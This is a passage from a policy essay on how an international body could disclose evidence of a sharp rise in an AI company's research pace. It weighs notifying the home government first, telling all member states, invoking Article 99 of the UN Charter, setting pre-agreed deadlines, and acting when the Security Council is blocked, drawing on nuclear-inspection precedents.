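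An attack is the worst outcome and the least likely. The June 2025 finding probably did not cause the strikes on Iran, but it gave supporters of the strikes another argument. A government that feared a rival would soon have decisive AI systems might use a report in the same way to justify sabotage, a cyberattack or even the bombing of a data centre. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on the other would be much more dangerous for either of them than bombing Iran was for Israel or the United States. Covert sabotage would be less risky and harder to trace. Nobody has yet made an AI finding of this kind, so there is no evidence of how governments would react. But these dangers grow as more people learn the details, which is a reason to consider who else the holder could tell, and in what order.

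### Telling the home government first

The home government should be told first because only it could make the company change course quickly. The IAEA similarly gives the inspected state its results before governors see a report. Telling the home government first would also expose the company's secrets to the fewest people, and would let officials check with the company whether the holder of the evidence has interpreted it correctly.

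But that government could use the time to protect its own firm or exploit the advance. A deadline would limit this. The International Civil Aviation Organization's 90 days would probably be too long for AI, since the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about two thirds in that time if it doubled every four months. Two weeks would give a government time to confirm the facts, though not to write a law.

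The two leading governments could then talk privately. Disputes under START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, went to a joint commission that met in private, and diplomats resolved them, according to Wasil and colleagues. The new channel between the United States and China could serve a similar purpose. But each government would control what it disclosed, and the commission under New START stopped meeting when relations broke down, so the holder could not rely on this channel alone.

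### Telling every member state at once

If the holder told all its members on the same day, no government would have the information to itself. Nuclear accident reporting is a precedent for sharing bad news without blame. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them across borders. The notice gives the facts about a release and does not accuse anyone of a breach.

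Governments are considering something similar for AI. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Guterres proposed a framework that would include reporting serious incidents across borders. He said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). This was only a political appeal, and there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, according to Berliner Zeitung. The proposal as described would also miss the hypothetical case, in which nothing has gone wrong, unless governments agreed to report a sharp rise in the pace of research too.

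Notifying everyone is fast because it needs no vote, and it gives smaller countries information they would otherwise get last. But it also spreads the risks of theft and racing as widely as possible. It would work better for a short notice that gives the size of the speed-up and the holder's confidence in it than for a full report.

### The Secretary-General and Article 99

Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion "may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". The article does not require a breach, a board or a vote, so using it would avoid the legal problem of the missing baseline. A convinced Secretary-General could act within a day.

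The Secretary-General would first have to learn of the danger, and he has no inspectors in AI companies. A confidentiality rule like the IAEA's would bar the staff of the body holding the evidence from telling him, so governments would have to name him in that body's founding treaty as someone its director may inform. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 could advise him on whether the evidence was sound, though it too has no right to see companies' records.

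Article 99 also gives the Council no extra powers and does not affect the veto. Guterres invoked it in December 2023 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* notes, so his successor would have to decide whether to use the power against the wishes of the United States or China, knowing that any of the five permanent members can block a second term. Article 99 is worth keeping as a backstop in case the holder's board had split or was refusing to meet, but it would be unwise to rely on a Secretary-General taking that risk.

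### A rule agreed beforehand

Most of the difficulties described so far come from having to decide everything after the company and its government are known. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a reportable speed-up, how long each step may take and whom to inform at each stage. Automatic measures by the Council would meet the same resistance as Goldschmidt's proposal for nuclear breaches, but a rule could govern the holder's own conduct without changing the Council's powers.

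American regulation of medical devices offers one model for the trigger. According to Rost, the Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI device file a plan that sets out in advance which changes are acceptable and which require a new review. An AI developer could similarly declare a range for how fast it expected its research to go over the next year, and explain any expected increase, such as one due to a new data centre. A pace well above that range would start the procedure. Companies would be tempted to declare a generous range, so the holder would need the power to reject it.

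The deadlines would matter more. The holder might have two weeks to hear the developer and its government, and the board two more to decide. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow by about 17 per cent in those four weeks. If the board reached no decision, a short notice would go to all members unless a large majority voted to stop it, as with the OPCW's challenge inspections. This default would have prevented the long wait between the 2025 finding on Iran and the 2026 report, because governors who wanted more time would have needed a large majority to get it.

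One objection is that staff might hesitate to make a finding if they knew it would start a clock, as they might under Goldschmidt's plan. A short timetable would also lead to more false alarms, and a few of those could ruin the holder's reputation before a real case came along. The best protection is probably a modest first notice, stating only that the pace has risen and that the holder has not yet explained it. The larger objection is that the United States and China would have to agree to the rule, and the Americans were rejecting much weaker arrangements in September 2026. Both governments would find the rule easier to accept before they knew whose company would trigger it, because a government whose company had pulled clearly ahead would have much less reason to sign.

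### If the Council is blocked

Suppose the holder reports an American company and the United States vetoes every proposal that follows. The usual argument for reporting anyway is that it puts the facts on record, and the nuclear cases give this some support. After the Board's report of February 2003, no Council member could plausibly dispute that North Korea had expelled the inspectors, even though the Council did nothing for more than three years. The Council never acted on Syria, but the Board's 2011 finding stayed on record, and the government that replaced Assad's let inspectors back in.

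The record can also be useful outside the Council. When the Council cannot act, groups of governments sometimes negotiate for themselves, as Findlay notes of North Korea and Iran, and then have the Agency check the result. With AI, they might also be able to restrict access to markets. President Emmanuel Macron of France has argued that this access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. Without asking the Council, European governments could apply that idea to a company that refused to let the holder check its research. Their case would be much stronger if an international body had already confirmed the facts.

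The record is less useful when time is short. Syria's record became useful again after more than a decade, and an AI company's research would have changed beyond recognition by then. The facts would also need to reach people who could act on them within weeks. A secret report to the Council would reach fifteen governments, including the one casting the veto. A short public statement that the company's research pace had doubled, and that the holder could not fully explain why, would also reach legislators, customers, the company's own staff and every competitor. Because competitors would see it, the holder should decide in advance what such a statement may contain.
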